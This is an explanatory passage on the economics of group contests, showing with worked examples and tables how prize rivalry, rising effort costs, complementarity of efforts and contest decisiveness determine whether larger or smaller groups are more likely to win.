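The power on the right is the size exponent, φ (phi). Raising the ratio of group sizes to this power gives the ratio of group strengths, so the larger group is favoured when φ is positive and the smaller group when it is negative. When costs are constant and a group's effort is the sum of its members' efforts, φ = −δ. This is zero for a public prize and negative for any other, so the larger group can tie but never be the favourite.

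| Rivalry of the prize | Size exponent (φ) | Total effort of A (9 members) | Total effort of B (4 members) | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 (public) | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| δ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| δ = 1 (private) | −1 | 2.37 | 5.33 | 30.8% |

Even slight rivalry makes the smaller group more likely to win, though not by much if the groups are similar in size. With δ = 0.1, the group of nine still wins 48 per cent of the time. At the same δ, a group a thousand times as large as its rival would win only a third of the time.

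The tie also depends on two conditions, identified by Kolmar and Rommeswinkel, that hold when members' efforts are added up. The same total effort must have the same effect however many people supply it, and doubling every member's effort must double the group's strength. They prove that under these conditions, adding a member who values the prize as much as the others do doesn't change the group's chance of winning, however many rival groups there are. The first condition is doubtful for political protest, because it requires 10,000 people demonstrating for ten hours to have the same effect as 100,000 people demonstrating for one. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel think the larger crowd may have more effect when it attracts more media coverage. If it does, a public prize favours the larger group.

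Constant cost is the assumption most likely to fail when contributions are substantial. With the public prize, each member of B gives 6.25 and each member of A gives only 2.78. If each additional unit of effort costs a person more than the last, the next unit costs a member of B more than a member of A, and A outspends B instead of tying. This can be true even of money, because someone who has already given a large part of their income will miss the next dollar more. Riaz, Shogren and Johnson (1995) allowed for this by having members weigh a public prize against their private spending, and their results suggest that a group's total effort then rises with its size.

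## Rising costs: why the larger group contributes more in total

Suppose the prize is again a public one of 100, but the cost of effort is now quadratic (γ = 2), so that one more unit costs about e to someone already giving e. Groups of unequal size then no longer tie. If both groups had a total of 12, each of A's nine members would give 1.33 and each of B's four would give 3. Because the totals are equal and everybody values victory at 100, a little more effort would return 2.08 per unit to any member of either group. But it would cost a member of A only 1.33 per unit, and a member of B 3. Members of A would therefore give more and members of B less, so A's total would be larger than B's.

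When each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, the next unit costs less for someone who has done a little than for someone who has done a lot. This favors the larger group, because four people who want to match nine must each do more than twice as much. Members of the larger group still free-ride and each contribute less, but their numbers more than make up for it. Gürtler and Kräkel (2003), in *Who is declared dead lives longer*, call the advantage of having more contributors the quantity effect and set it against the free-riding effect. Which effect is larger depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises.

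A's lead has a limit, because the further ahead A gets, the less its own effort adds to its chance of winning.

### From one member's choice to the ratio of totals

The size of the lead follows from the first-order condition, in four steps. Victory is worth Y/n_A^δ to a member of A, and with a cost of e^γ/γ the marginal cost of effort is e^(γ−1). In equilibrium the return to a little more effort equals its cost:

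(Y / n_A^δ) × X_B / (X_A + X_B)² = e_A^(γ−1)

The left-hand side is the same for all nine members. When marginal cost rises with effort, it equals that value at only one level of effort, so everyone in a group gives the same amount. Constant costs did not determine how much each member gives.

Next, multiply both sides by e_A. On the left, write e_A as X_A/n_A, since the group's total is its membership times what each member gives:

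e_A^γ = (Y / n_A^(1+δ)) × X_A X_B / (X_A + X_B)²

The last fraction is A's share of total effort times B's share. Those shares are the groups' chances of winning, p and 1 − p, so

e_A^γ = p(1 − p)Y / n_A^(1+δ)

The same steps for B give the same expression with n_B in place of n_A, because swapping p and 1 − p leaves their product unchanged. Dividing A's equation by B's removes the product and the prize:

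e_A / e_B = (n_B / n_A)^((1+δ)/γ)

Since A has n_A/n_B times as many members as B, the ratio of totals is

X_A / X_B = (n_A / n_B)^φ, where φ = 1 − (1 + δ)/γ

When γ = 1, this exponent equals −δ, its value under constant costs. Cheikbossian and Fayat derive the formula as a special case of a model in which members' efforts may also reinforce one another.

With quadratic costs and a public prize, φ is one-half. The ratio of A's total to B's is the square root of 9/4, or 3 to 2, so A wins 60 per cent of the time, and p(1 − p)Y is 0.6 × 0.4 × 100 = 24. Each member of A contributes the square root of 24/9, or 1.63, and each member of B contributes the square root of 24/4, or 2.45. The totals are 14.7 for A and 9.8 for B.

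| Cost of effort | Prize | Each of 9 in A gives | Each of 4 in B gives | Total effort of A | Total effort of B | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (γ = 2) | Public | 1.63 | 2.45 | 14.7 | 9.8 | 60% |
| Quadratic (γ = 2) | Private | 0.56 | 1.25 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
| Cubic (γ = 3) | Public | 1.37 | 1.80 | 12.4 | 7.2 | 63.2% |
| Cubic (γ = 3) | Private | 0.67 | 1.15 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 56.7% |

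Only comparisons between the two groups in the same row of the table are meaningful. A unit of effort costs different amounts under the two cost functions, so the table doesn't show whether steeper costs make people put in more or less effort.

In every row, each member of the larger group gives less than a member of the smaller one, but the larger group gives at least as much in total. Even with a private prize, A now wins at least half the time, compared with less than a third under constant costs. If effort had a quadratic cost, Pareto's thousand people would win half the time against their one opponent, instead of one time in 1,001.

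### Headcount, free-riding and dilution

The exponent is easier to interpret when written as three terms:

φ = 1 − 1/γ − δ/γ

The term 1 represents headcount. If people gave the same amount whatever the size of their group, a group of nine would have 9/4 times the strength of a group of four. The term −1/γ represents free-riding, and −δ/γ represents the dilution of the prize, which gives each member of a larger group less to fight for.

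Steeper costs shrink both negative terms because they make effort less responsive to incentives. Suppose that p(1 − p)Y/n^(1+δ) is four times as large for one person as for another. The person with the stronger incentive contributes four times as much if costs are constant, twice as much if they are quadratic, and about 1.6 times as much if they are cubic. As costs get steeper, individual effort differs less, so the number of members has more influence on the outcome.

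To check that −1/γ really is free-riding, imagine that each group could act as one body and set everyone's effort for the good of the whole membership. It would count the benefit of extra effort to all n members instead of one, so the return in the first-order condition would be n times as large. Each member would then give an effort satisfying

e^γ = p(1 − p)Y / n^δ

and the ratio of totals would be (n_A/n_B)^(1 − δ/γ). The free-riding term has gone and the other two remain. Since δ is at most 1 and γ at least 1, this exponent is never negative, so a larger group that acts as one body never does worse than a smaller one that does the same.

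| Cost exponent | Prize | Headcount | Free-riding | Dilution | φ | A's chance if both groups act as one body | A's chance when members decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | Public | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 69.2% | 50% |
| γ = 1 | Private | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 50% | 30.8% |
| γ = 2 | Public | +1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 69.2% | 60% |
| γ = 2 | Private | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 60% | 50% |
| γ = 3 | Public | +1 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 69.2% | 63.2% |
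| γ = 3 | Private | +1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 63.2% | 56.7% |

Free-riding always reduces the larger group's odds of winning. It multiplies A's odds by 4/9 when γ is 1, by 2/3 when γ is 2, and by about 3/4 when γ is 3. Whether A loses its lead depends on how large the lead would be without free-riding. With a private prize and γ = 1.5, A would win 57 per cent of the time if each group acted as one body, but wins 43 per cent of the time when members decide alone, so Olson's mechanism turns the favourite into the underdog. With a public prize and any rise in marginal cost, it only narrows A's lead.

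The larger group is the favourite when γ is greater than 1 + δ. This means γ must exceed 1 if the prize is public, 1.5 if it is halfway between public and private (δ = 0.5), and 2 if it is private. At the threshold the groups tie, although Cheikbossian and Fayat word their result as if the larger group were still the favourite.

Steeper costs raise the larger group's chance of winning only up to a limit. As γ grows, φ approaches 1 but never reaches it, so a group of nine can't beat a group of four more than nine times in 13. In this model, a member of the larger group never gives more than a member of the smaller one.

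### Esteban and Ray's result

Esteban and Ray's model is more general than the formula for φ. It allows any number of groups, and any smooth cost function whose marginal cost starts at zero and rises. It also describes the prize differently, as a mixture of a public part worth P to each member and a private part M that the members divide. A member of a winning group of n receives

λP + (1 − λ)M/n

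The weight λ (lambda) measures how public the prize is, so it falls as the rivalry δ rises. A purely public prize has λ = 1 and δ = 0, and a purely private one has λ = 0 and δ = 1.

Between those extremes, λ and δ describe different kinds of prize. Suppose P and M are both 100 and λ is one-half. Each of four winners receives 50 from the public part and 12.5 from the private part, so 80 per cent of each winner's prize is public. With nine winners, the private part falls to about 5.6 each and the public share rises to 90 per cent. A member still gets the public 50 however large the group becomes. Under the formula Y/n^δ, any rivalry makes a member's whole prize shrink towards zero as the group grows. Esteban and Ray's mixture is a better fit for a region that wins autonomy and a mineral deposit, because the residents divide the mining revenue but not the autonomy. The δ formula suits a prize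 such as a park that gets more crowded with every user.

Esteban and Ray measure how fast costs rise by the elasticity of marginal cost, α (alpha), which is the percentage by which marginal cost rises when a person's effort rises by 1 per cent. For the cost function e^γ/γ, where e is effort, α equals γ − 1 at every level of effort, so linear costs have α = 0, quadratic costs α = 1 and cubic costs α = 2. For other cost functions α can vary with effort, and Esteban and Ray's conditions use its lowest value.

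Their central condition compares two percentages. Take two groups in the same contest, one with 1 per cent more members than the other, and suppose that their totals were equal. Each member of the larger group would be giving about 1 per cent less, so their marginal cost would be α per cent lower. The prize would also be worth less to each of them, but only the private part shrinks with numbers. If 80 per cent of the prize is public, its value to a member falls by 0.2 per cent. When marginal cost falls by more than the value of the prize, members of the larger group gain by giving more, so the totals can't be equal and the larger group must be ahead. The larger group is therefore more likely to win if

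public share of the prize ≥ 1 − α

where the public share is the one that members of the smaller group receive. With the half-and-half prize and groups of four and nine, α need only be 0.2, a cost exponent of 1.2.

Proposition 1 applies this to groups within a single equilibrium. If α is above 1 at every level of effort, a larger group is more likely to win than a smaller one, however private the prize is. If α is lower, the result holds once the public share passes the threshold. Larger groups meet the threshold more easily because each member's private part is smaller. If P and M are still equal and the public part has a tenth of the weight, it makes up 31 per cent of each member's prize in a winning group of four, and α has to be at least 0.69. In a winning group of a thousand, it makes up 99 per cent, and α has to be only about 0.01. So if the prize has any public part and α never falls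 to zero, the larger of two groups is more likely to win whenever both are sufficiently large.

The paper's abstract slightly overstates the advantage of large groups. According to the abstract, larger groups are more effective no matter how private the prize is if costs have the elasticity of a quadratic function "or higher". But with an exactly quadratic cost and a purely private prize, marginal cost and the value of the prize fall by the same percentage, so larger and smaller groups are equally effective. The proposition itself correctly requires α to be above 1.

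Esteban and Ray also show that Olson's conclusion holds for groups of every size in only two cases. In the first, marginal cost is constant and the prize is at least partly private. In the second, the prize is purely private and α is below 1. They treat both cases as extreme, because most prizes have some public part and most effort gets harder to supply as more is supplied. Elsewhere in the paper they write that Olson's result is guaranteed only when marginal cost is constant and the prize is purely private, but by their own equation either case is enough.

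Chamberlin, analyzing a single group, asked how far a member cuts back when the other members give more. Esteban and Ray show that the cutback is less than one for one exactly when the elasticity α is above zero. In the quadratic example with a public prize, a member of A cuts back by about 0.12 units for each unit that the other eight add, and a member of B by about 0.17, compared with a full unit under constant costs.

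### When one group grows

Proposition 2 concerns a group that gains members while the others stay the same size. Its chance of winning rises under the same condition. Suppose A recruits a tenth member when costs are quadratic and the prize is public. A's total contribution rises from 14.7 to 15.4, and its chance of winning rises from 60 to 61.3 per cent. B's four members respond by reducing their total slightly, from 9.80 to 9.74.

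The proof works for any number of groups. If one group grows, it would want a larger share than before at the old level of combined effort, while every other group would want the same share. The shares would then add up to more than 100 per cent, so combined effort must rise until they total 100 per cent. Higher combined effort reduces every other group's share, so the group that has grown must gain the share they lose.

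Even when a larger group is more likely to win, its members receive lower payoffs than members of smaller groups if the prize is purely private.

Esteban and Ray begin their case against Olson with the maxim "divide and conquer". They argue that if smaller groups were more effective, splitting an opponent would strengthen the opposition, yet rulers have divided their opponents throughout history. Their model supports the maxim only in part. Suppose a group of four competes with a group of eight for a public prize at quadratic cost. The four win 41 per cent of the time. If the eight split into two groups of four that want different things, all three groups have an equal chance, and the original four win only 33 per cent of the time. Each fragment is weaker than the united eight were, as Proposition 1 implies. But people in smaller groups free-ride less, so the two fragments together put in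 more effort than the eight did. In this model, dividing an opponent helps the ruler only if the fragments are less of a threat for some other reason, for example because the ruler would accept what one of them wants.

### Whether marginal cost rises

Time is the clearest case of rising marginal cost, because there are only 24 hours in a day. Money is less clear. Esteban and Ray point out that if people could borrow without limit at a fixed interest rate, each further dollar for lobbying would cost that dollar plus interest, so marginal cost would be constant. But lenders set limits, especially if they suspect the borrower will spend the loan on lobbying. People then have to use their own funds, and each further dollar means giving up something they value more than what they gave up for the previous one, so marginal cost rises.

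*Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* (DellaVigna, List and colleagues, 2021) estimates α for paid work from how effort in short jobs responded to changes in pay. In one experiment, 446 workers stuffed envelopes for charities and a grocery store. Raising the piece rate from nothing to 20 cents an envelope increased output by only 12 per cent, which implies that the cost of working faster rises very steeply, with α around 9.5. In another, workers hired online had checked 40 addresses and could check up to 20 more. On average they checked 3.8 more for no extra pay and 12.6 more at four cents each, giving an α of 2.5. A third experiment asked people who had just finished two hours of data entry to stay for up to another hour. They stayed 2.5 minutes on average for nothing, 15.6 minutes for 25 cents a minute and 29.9 minutes for 50 cents. The estimate of α was about 1, but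 the uncertainty ran from 0 to nearly 12, so costs could be constant or rise extremely steeply.

Taken at face value, the two precise estimates imply that the larger group is more likely to win even when the prize is private. But both come from short clerical jobs, and the one for working faster has little bearing on most group contests, where people mainly choose how much time or money to give. An estimate of the cost of extra time would be the most useful, but DellaVigna and colleagues could not estimate it precisely.

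Marginal cost can also rise in effect when it doesn't rise in dollars. *Group specific public goods, orchestration of interest groups with free riding* points out that a model with non-linear lobbying costs can be read as one in which effort has decreasing returns. With a quadratic cost, a person who spends four times as much produces only twice as much effort, and the model is the same whether the money becomes harder to spare or achieves less. For example, a legislator may pay attention to a constituent's first letter and much less to the tenth. This helps the larger group only if returns diminish for each contributor separately. If the tenth letter achieves less than the first even when ten different people write them, having more writers does not avoid the problem, and the diminishing returns belong in the contest success function.

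### The first unit of effort

Esteban and Ray's assumption that marginal cost starts at zero matters as much as the assumption that it rises. But the first dollar someone gives away costs a dollar, and the first hour of volunteering uses up an hour. If marginal cost is 1 + e instead of e, it rises just as fast but starts at 1. A's chance of winning then falls from 60 to 58 per cent with a public prize, and from 50 to 40 per cent with a private prize, which makes the smaller group the favourite again.

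When marginal cost is 1 + e, its elasticity is e/(1 + e), which is close to zero when e is small. Members of very large groups each contribute very little, so their marginal cost is practically constant over the relevant range, and the results for constant costs apply again.

The sugar program shows how much the outcome can depend on the assumption about costs. Suppose again that each of 14,000 growers has $150,000 at stake and each of 335 million consumers has $10. With a quadratic cost, each member's effort is proportional to that member's stake, so a group's total effort is proportional to its total stake. The first-order conditions then make the consumers' odds of winning equal to the square root of the ratio of their total stake to the growers'. The consumers have $3.35 billion at stake in total and the growers $2.1 billion, so the consumers have a 56 per cent chance of winning, compared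 with one chance in 15,000 under constant costs.

In that equilibrium, each consumer contributes about 1/19,000 as much as a grower. The consumers contribute more in total only because all 335 million of them contribute. A fixed cost of participating, like the one in Pecorino and Temimi's model, would rule out contributions this small.

Some people, however, do seem to find the first bit of effort no burden. DellaVigna and colleagues found that some of their workers did extra work for no pay, and they attribute unpaid effort to the satisfaction of contributing or to a norm of working hard. A supporter who enjoys an evening of canvassing doesn't need a share of the prize as a reason to do it. Members of a political movement may resemble the model's contributors more closely than shoppers do.

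### Rich donors and poor volunteers

Esteban and Ray use their account of costs to predict the size of lobbying groups. Poor people find it harder to borrow and are more likely to contribute time than money, so their marginal cost should rise steeply as they contribute more. Contests over welfare, job training or Medicare should therefore produce large groups. Rich people can give money, and their marginal cost may barely rise, so lobbies for tax cuts or tariffs should be narrow and small.

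They also observe that lobbies tend to seek help for a broad category of people. If small groups were always stronger, they argue, the very poorest would form their own lobby and insist that people slightly better off did not deserve support. This is weak evidence for the theory, because a lobby may describe its members broadly to persuade voters and legislators, regardless of how its size affects free-riding.

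American campaign finance law includes both kinds of cost. Cameron (2026), in *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*, reports that a person may give a candidate at most $3,500 per election, but that a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of the candidates, may accept gifts of any size. For a donor who wants to give a candidate more than $3,500, the cap works like a marginal cost that becomes infinite at that amount. If every supporter on both sides gave the maximum, each side's total would depend only on its number of supporters, as it would with φ = 1.

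Gifts to super PACs have no such limit, and a few people dominate them. OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, reports that 100 individuals supplied 64 per cent of outside spending in the 2026 midterms. Elon Musk gave about $445 million, roughly 0.05 per cent of a fortune of nearly a trillion dollars. The last million was probably not much harder for him to spare than the first. Constant cost is the better approximation for donors like him, so having more supporters does not in itself give a side an advantage.

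This supports Esteban and Ray's view of who faces rising costs, but it does not show that a few rich donors beat many small ones. Most of the money in those elections backed Republicans, but the Democrats won the House and the Senate. Elections depend on votes as well as spending, and each voter has only one vote.

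## How efforts combine and how decisive they are

Adding up members' efforts makes sense for money, because a campaign can spend ten gifts of $100 just as it spends one gift of $1,000. It makes less sense for protest. Cheikbossian and Fayat mention the 2016 demonstrations against South Korea's president Park Geun-hye, which were powerful because so many people gathered at the same place and time. A few protesters could not have had the same effect by demonstrating for months.

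Cheikbossian and Fayat model this with a constant-elasticity function, which economists also use to describe how labour and machines combine in production. If the members of a group give e_1, e_2 and so on up to e_n, the group's strength is

F = (e_1^σ + e_2^σ + … + e_n^σ)^(1/σ)

The complementarity parameter σ (sigma) lies between 0 and 1. When σ = 1, the formula is a plain sum of efforts. When σ = 1/2, it adds the square roots of the efforts and squares the total. In that case, one person who gives 4 produces a strength of 4, while four people who give 1 each produce 16.

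### The full size exponent

If all n members give the same effort e, their group's strength is n^(1/σ) × e. If one member then gives slightly more, strength rises by n^(1/σ − 1) per unit of added effort. With σ = 1/2, this is nine in the group of nine and four in the group of four.

One might expect members of the larger group to give more as a result. But their group is also stronger to begin with, and the stronger a group already is, the less another unit of strength adds to its chance of winning. The first-order condition for a member of A contains both effects:

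(Y / n_A^δ) × F_B / (F_A + F_B)² × n_A^(1/σ − 1) = e_A^(γ−1)

Multiply both sides by e_A. On the left, n_A^(1/σ − 1) × e_A is the group's strength divided by its membership, F_A/n_A, so

e_A^γ = p(1 − p)Y / n_A^(1+δ)

This is the same equation as for additive efforts, and σ has dropped out of it. Each member of A therefore still gives (n_B/n_A)^((1+δ)/γ) times as much as each member of B. Complementarity only changes how the efforts turn into strength. Multiplying the ratio of efforts by (n_A/n_B)^(1/σ) gives

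F_A / F_B = (n_A / n_B)^φ, where φ = 1/σ − (1 + δ)/γ

The headcount term has grown from 1 to 1/σ, and the terms for free-riding and dilution are unchanged. The larger group is more likely to win when σ is below γ/(1 + δ).

The table compares additive efforts with σ = 1/2 in the running example, at constant cost.

| Prize | σ | Each of 9 in A gives | Each of 4 in B gives | Total effort of A | Total effort of B | A's chance of winning |
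|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 | 2.78 | 6.25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Public | 1/2 | 2.37 | 5.33 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 69.2% |
| Private | 1 | 0.26 | 1.33 | 2.37 | 5.33 | 30.8% |
| Private | 1/2 | 0.31 | 1.56 | 2.78 | 6.25 | 50% |

With a public prize and σ = 1/2, φ is 2 − 1 = 1, so A's odds of winning are 9 to 4. The two groups put in the same total effort, but A's has more effect because it is spread over nine members. With a private prize, φ is 2 − 2 = 0 and the groups are equally likely to win, even though B puts in more than twice as much effort as A. Complementarity thus helps the larger group to win without helping it to outspend its rival. By Cheikbossian and Fayat's formula, the larger group wins a private prize more often only if σ is below 1/2, although they include 1/2 itself in the range.

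Complementarity also determines who contributes. When efforts add up at constant cost, one rich member may contribute everything. When σ is below 1, a little effort from a member who has given nothing adds far more to the group's strength than a little more from one who has already given a lot, so identical members give equal amounts.

If marginal costs also rise with effort, the larger group's chance of winning can exceed its share of the players. For a public prize, quadratic costs with σ = 1/2 give φ = 1.5, and A wins 77 per cent of the time. With additive efforts, A's chance of winning cannot exceed 9/13, or 69 per cent, for any cost function of the form e^γ/γ.

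Cheikbossian and Fayat leave out negative values of σ, although other economists have used them. If n people each give e, their combined strength is n^(1/σ) × e, which falls as n rises if σ is negative. At σ = −1, one person who gives 6 has a strength of 6, two people who each give 6 have a combined strength of 3, and three have a strength of 2. Cheikbossian and Fayat suggest this might describe managers who undercut one another to consolidate their own power, but they think it makes little sense for people fighting a common rival.

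### Complementarity or crowd size?

A low σ makes members' efforts more complementary and makes a given total effort more effective when more people supply it. These two effects need not occur together. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel distinguish them and call the second a positive group-size bias.

Under plain addition, their two demonstrations, of 10,000 people for ten hours and 100,000 people for one, are equally strong. Under the constant-elasticity formula, the larger crowd is ten times as strong if σ = 1/2 and about 1.3 times as strong if σ = 0.9. The bias could also be negative, favoring the smaller crowd, for instance if a ten-hour blockade would disrupt a capital but a one-hour march would change nothing.

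Kolmar and Rommeswinkel then rescale the constant-elasticity function so that spreading a given total effort over more people does not change a group's strength. Complementarity then makes no difference to identical members, who give the same effort at every σ, and groups of different sizes are equally likely to win a public prize when cost is constant. So the larger group's advantage in Cheikbossian and Fayat's model comes from the strength a group gains when the same total effort is spread over more people. Evidence that members' efforts are complementary would not be enough to show that a larger group is stronger. One would have to know how its strength changes when more people share the same amount of work.

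Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's other criterion is returns to scale, which concerns what happens when the same people all work harder. If doubling everybody's effort less than doubles the group's strength, returns are decreasing. The two criteria are easiest to compare if n people who each give e produce a strength of

n^a × e^b

Here b measures returns to scale, with b = 1 for constant returns and less than 1 for decreasing ones. The difference a − b measures group-size bias, since spreading a given total over twice as many people multiplies strength by 2^(a−b). At constant cost, each member's effort is proportional to b/n^(1+δ), and substituting this into the formula for strength gives

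φ = (a − b) − bδ

With a public prize the last term is zero, so the larger group is favoured exactly when the size bias is positive. This agrees with Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's two-group example, but not with a remark in their introduction that decreasing returns may make the larger group lose even when the size bias favours it.

With a private prize, returns to scale matter even when a − b is fixed, and decreasing returns help the larger group. Suppose a − b is 0.5. If b is 1, φ is −0.5 and A wins 40 per cent of the time. If b is 0.4, φ is 0.1 and A wins 52 per cent. Members of A work less hard because they have less at stake, but this hurts them less when strength depends less on how hard each person works. *Group size and group success in conflicts* (2020), the published version of Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's paper, allows for rivalry in the prize and renames the size bias "social-interactions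 effects".

Esteban and Ray's result about rising costs fits the same scheme, because a model with quadratic costs is equivalent to one with constant costs in which strength is the sum of the square roots of what members spend. That means a = 1 and b = 1/2, a positive size bias with decreasing returns. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel state in their working paper that the larger group gains the advantage when the cost exponent exceeds 2. That is the threshold for a private prize, but the prize in their model is public, so the threshold is 1.

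Even in the rescaled version, complementarity matters when members value the prize differently. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel show that a recruit then raises the group's chance of winning only if they value the prize enough, and that the required valuation is lower when efforts are more complementary. For the three members who value the prize at 100, 81 and 64, a recruit must value it at more than 100 if efforts simply add up, and at more than the group's average of about 82 if σ = 1/2. The threshold falls to 79 as efforts approach perfect complements.

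### The weakest and the strongest member

In some contests, the lowest effort in each group determines its chance of winning. In team pursuit speed skating, for example, the clock stops when a team's last skater crosses the line. Lee (2012), in *Weakest-link contests with group-specific public good prizes*, analysed contests of this kind and found no free-riding in equilibrium.

Suppose eight members of A give 10 each. The ninth gains nothing by giving 12, since the lowest effort would still be 10, and giving 8 would lower the whole group's effort to 8. So the ninth gives 10 too, as long as the effort is worth that much to one person. But members can also get stuck at a lower level. If everybody gives nothing, nobody can strengthen the group alone. The contest therefore has many equilibria. Lee shows that only one of them is coalition-proof, meaning that no group could do better by agreeing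 to change their efforts together.

In the running example with a public prize and constant costs, that equilibrium has all 13 people giving 25. The groups tie, although A's total effort is 225 and B's is 100. Extra members don't raise A's lowest effort or tempt anyone to give less, so the headcount and free-riding terms drop out of the size exponent, leaving only dilution, φ = −δ/γ. If the prize is private, each member of A has less to gain than each member of B, and A wins only four times in 13.

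Size can also hurt a group when its members value victory differently. Lee finds that the members who value it least play the decisive role, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who hardly cares about winning. Lee's remedy is for keener members to subsidise that person's effort, which they have a reason to do.

At the other extreme, only the best effort in each group counts. In a joint research venture, for example, one firm's high-quality innovation makes its partners' lesser innovations obsolete. Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013) show in *Top guns may not fire* that at most one member of each group contributes, because any effort below the group's highest is wasted. Each group therefore behaves like a single contestant. With a public prize of 100, one member of A and one member of B each contribute 25, and the groups tie.

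The size exponent is again −δ/γ, but here free-riding does hurt the larger group. If A acted as one body, it would count what victory is worth to all nine members and have its one contributor work harder. If both groups acted this way at constant cost, A would win nine times in 13.

The member who acts need not be the one who values victory most. Suppose that the active member of each group values victory at 100 and that a colleague in A values it at 250. The colleague already has an even chance of victory without contributing, which is worth 125. Taking over would mean giving at least as much as the active member does. The colleague's best choice would then be to give 54, which would win 68 per cent of the time and leave a net payoff of about 117. Chowdhury and colleagues call such equilibria perverse. These equilibria weaken the argument that large groups benefit from being more likely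 to include someone with an unusually strong interest in winning, because that person may leave the work to someone else.

### Lanchester's laws

Group size has its largest effect in models of war. Clausewitz, quoted by Kolmar and Rommeswinkel, held that no army in modern war had beaten one twice its size. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer writing during the First World War, worked out how much numbers should matter when soldiers shoot at each other from a distance.

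Let N_A and N_B be the numbers still fighting on each side. Each soldier of A puts enemies out of action at a rate k_A, and each soldier of B does so at a rate k_B. If everybody can aim at any enemy, each side's losses are proportional to the number of people shooting at it:

dN_B/dt = −k_A × N_A

dN_A/dt = −k_B × N_B

As the battle goes on, k_A N_A² and k_B N_B² both fall at the rate 2 k_A k_B N_A N_B, so the difference between them never changes. If k_A N_A² is larger at the start, it is still larger when one side has been wiped out, so the survivors must belong to A. A side's fighting strength is therefore its soldiers' skill times the square of their number, a result called the square law.

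If nine people fight four equally skilled opponents in this way, the difference between the squares of their numbers is 81 − 16 = 65. When the four are gone, the larger group has the square root of 65, or about eight, people left, so it loses only one. The four would have to be five times as effective individually to match the larger group. Larger numbers help because they produce more fire and spread the enemy's fire over more targets.

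The square law gives a stronger reason to divide an opponent than Esteban and Ray's model does. Nine soldiers would lose to 12 together, but they would win both battles if they could fight the 12 as two separate groups of six. The first battle would leave them with the square root of 81 − 36, or about 6.7 soldiers, and the second would leave them with three.

Lanchester's linear law applies when soldiers cannot concentrate their attacks. In a narrow pass where people fight one against one, the extra members of the larger side must wait their turn. Both sides' losses then depend on the number of duels in progress, and k_A N_A − k_B N_B stays constant. Nine people who fight four equally effective opponents this way lose four, and the four would need to be only 2.25 times as effective to match the nine.

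These laws of attrition assume that every soldier fights as hard as possible, and under them the stronger side is certain to win. Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution*, combine the square law with the usual lottery. In their model of coalitions among apes and early humans, a coalition's strength is its members' average fighting ability times the square of their number, and its chance of winning is its share of total strength. A coalition of nine would beat a coalition of four with the same average ability 83.5 per cent of the time.

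Members of those coalitions don't weigh the cost of fighting against their chance of winning. If they could choose how hard to fight, free-riding would reduce the larger side's advantage. Under the square law, strength is n² times average effort, which matches the constant-elasticity formula with σ = 1/2 when all members contribute equally. With a public prize and constant costs, each member of the coalition of nine would fight four-ninths as hard as each member of the coalition of four, and the larger side's odds would fall from 81:16 to 9:4.

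### More and less decisive contests

Tullock's general formula raises each group's strength to a power r, the contest's decisiveness. A little more strength then raises A's chance of winning at the rate r × p(1 − p)/F_A, which is r times the rate in the basic lottery at the same chances. The condition for a member's effort becomes

e_A^γ = r × p(1 − p)Y / n_A^(1+δ)

The same factor r appears in the condition for B, so it cancels when one divides the two. The ratio of efforts stays the same, and so does the ratio of strengths, (n_A/n_B)^φ. But the odds of winning are the ratio of strengths raised to the power r, so

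p_A / p_B = (n_A / n_B)^(rφ)

Decisiveness (r) multiplies the exponent without changing its sign, so raising it widens the leading group's advantage and leaves a tie unchanged. With quadratic costs, additive efforts and a public prize, φ is 0.5, and A wins 55 per cent of the time at r = 0.5, 60 per cent at r = 1 and 69 per cent at r = 2. With constant costs and a private prize, φ is −1, and raising r from 0.5 to 1 lowers A's chance of winning from 40 to 31 per cent.

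The formula works only if the effort that satisfies the first-order condition is each member's best choice. When r is 1 or less, it always is, because each further unit of strength adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. Chowdhury and colleagues assume diminishing gains of this kind in their best-shot model. When r is above 1, the first units of strength add little to the chance of winning and later ones add more, so a member may do better by giving nothing.

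The equilibrium holds only up to a certain value of r, which depends on how much one person could save by dropping out. Suppose the prize is public, costs are constant and one member on each side pays for everything. Each gives 25r and has an even chance of winning 100, so the expected payoff is 50 − 25r. Once r passes 2, this is negative and the contributor would rather stop. With a private prize, the groups are unequal and the limit falls to about 1.34. If members share the payments equally, nobody can save more than their own part, so the equilibrium holds at higher values of r. For nine against four with a public prize, it holds until r reaches about 4.7, when a member of B would prefer to drop out.

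### When the stronger side always wins

As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the strongest group wins for certain and nobody gets their effort back, win or lose. Predictable efforts are then hard to sustain. If B knew that A's strength would be 30, B would either produce slightly more than 30 or give up, and if B gave up, A would be wasting its effort. People therefore either choose their efforts at random, so that nobody can narrowly outbid them, or are uncertain about their rivals for some other reason.

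Eliaz and Wu (2016), in *A Simple Model of Competition Between Teams*, model a contest between two teams of unequal size in which uncertainty comes from private information. All members of a team place the same value on winning and know that value, but they know only the probability distribution of the other team's value. Each member's effort e adds h(e) to the team's score, each unit of effort costs 1, and the team with the higher score wins a public prize.

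The effect of team size depends on the shape of h. If returns to effort diminish, the larger team is more likely to win. If the score is proportional to total effort, both teams are equally likely to win. If returns increase, the smaller team is more likely to win. The first two results match those of the lottery models, since diminishing returns have the same effect as rising costs.

The running example shows how closely Eliaz and Wu's model matches the lottery model. Suppose that h(e) is the square root of e and that a team's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Eliaz and Wu's equations then have an exact solution, in which an A team that values victory at 21 produces the same score as a B team that values it at 50. A wins with probability 9/13. The lottery model gives the same probability when costs are quadratic and r = 2.

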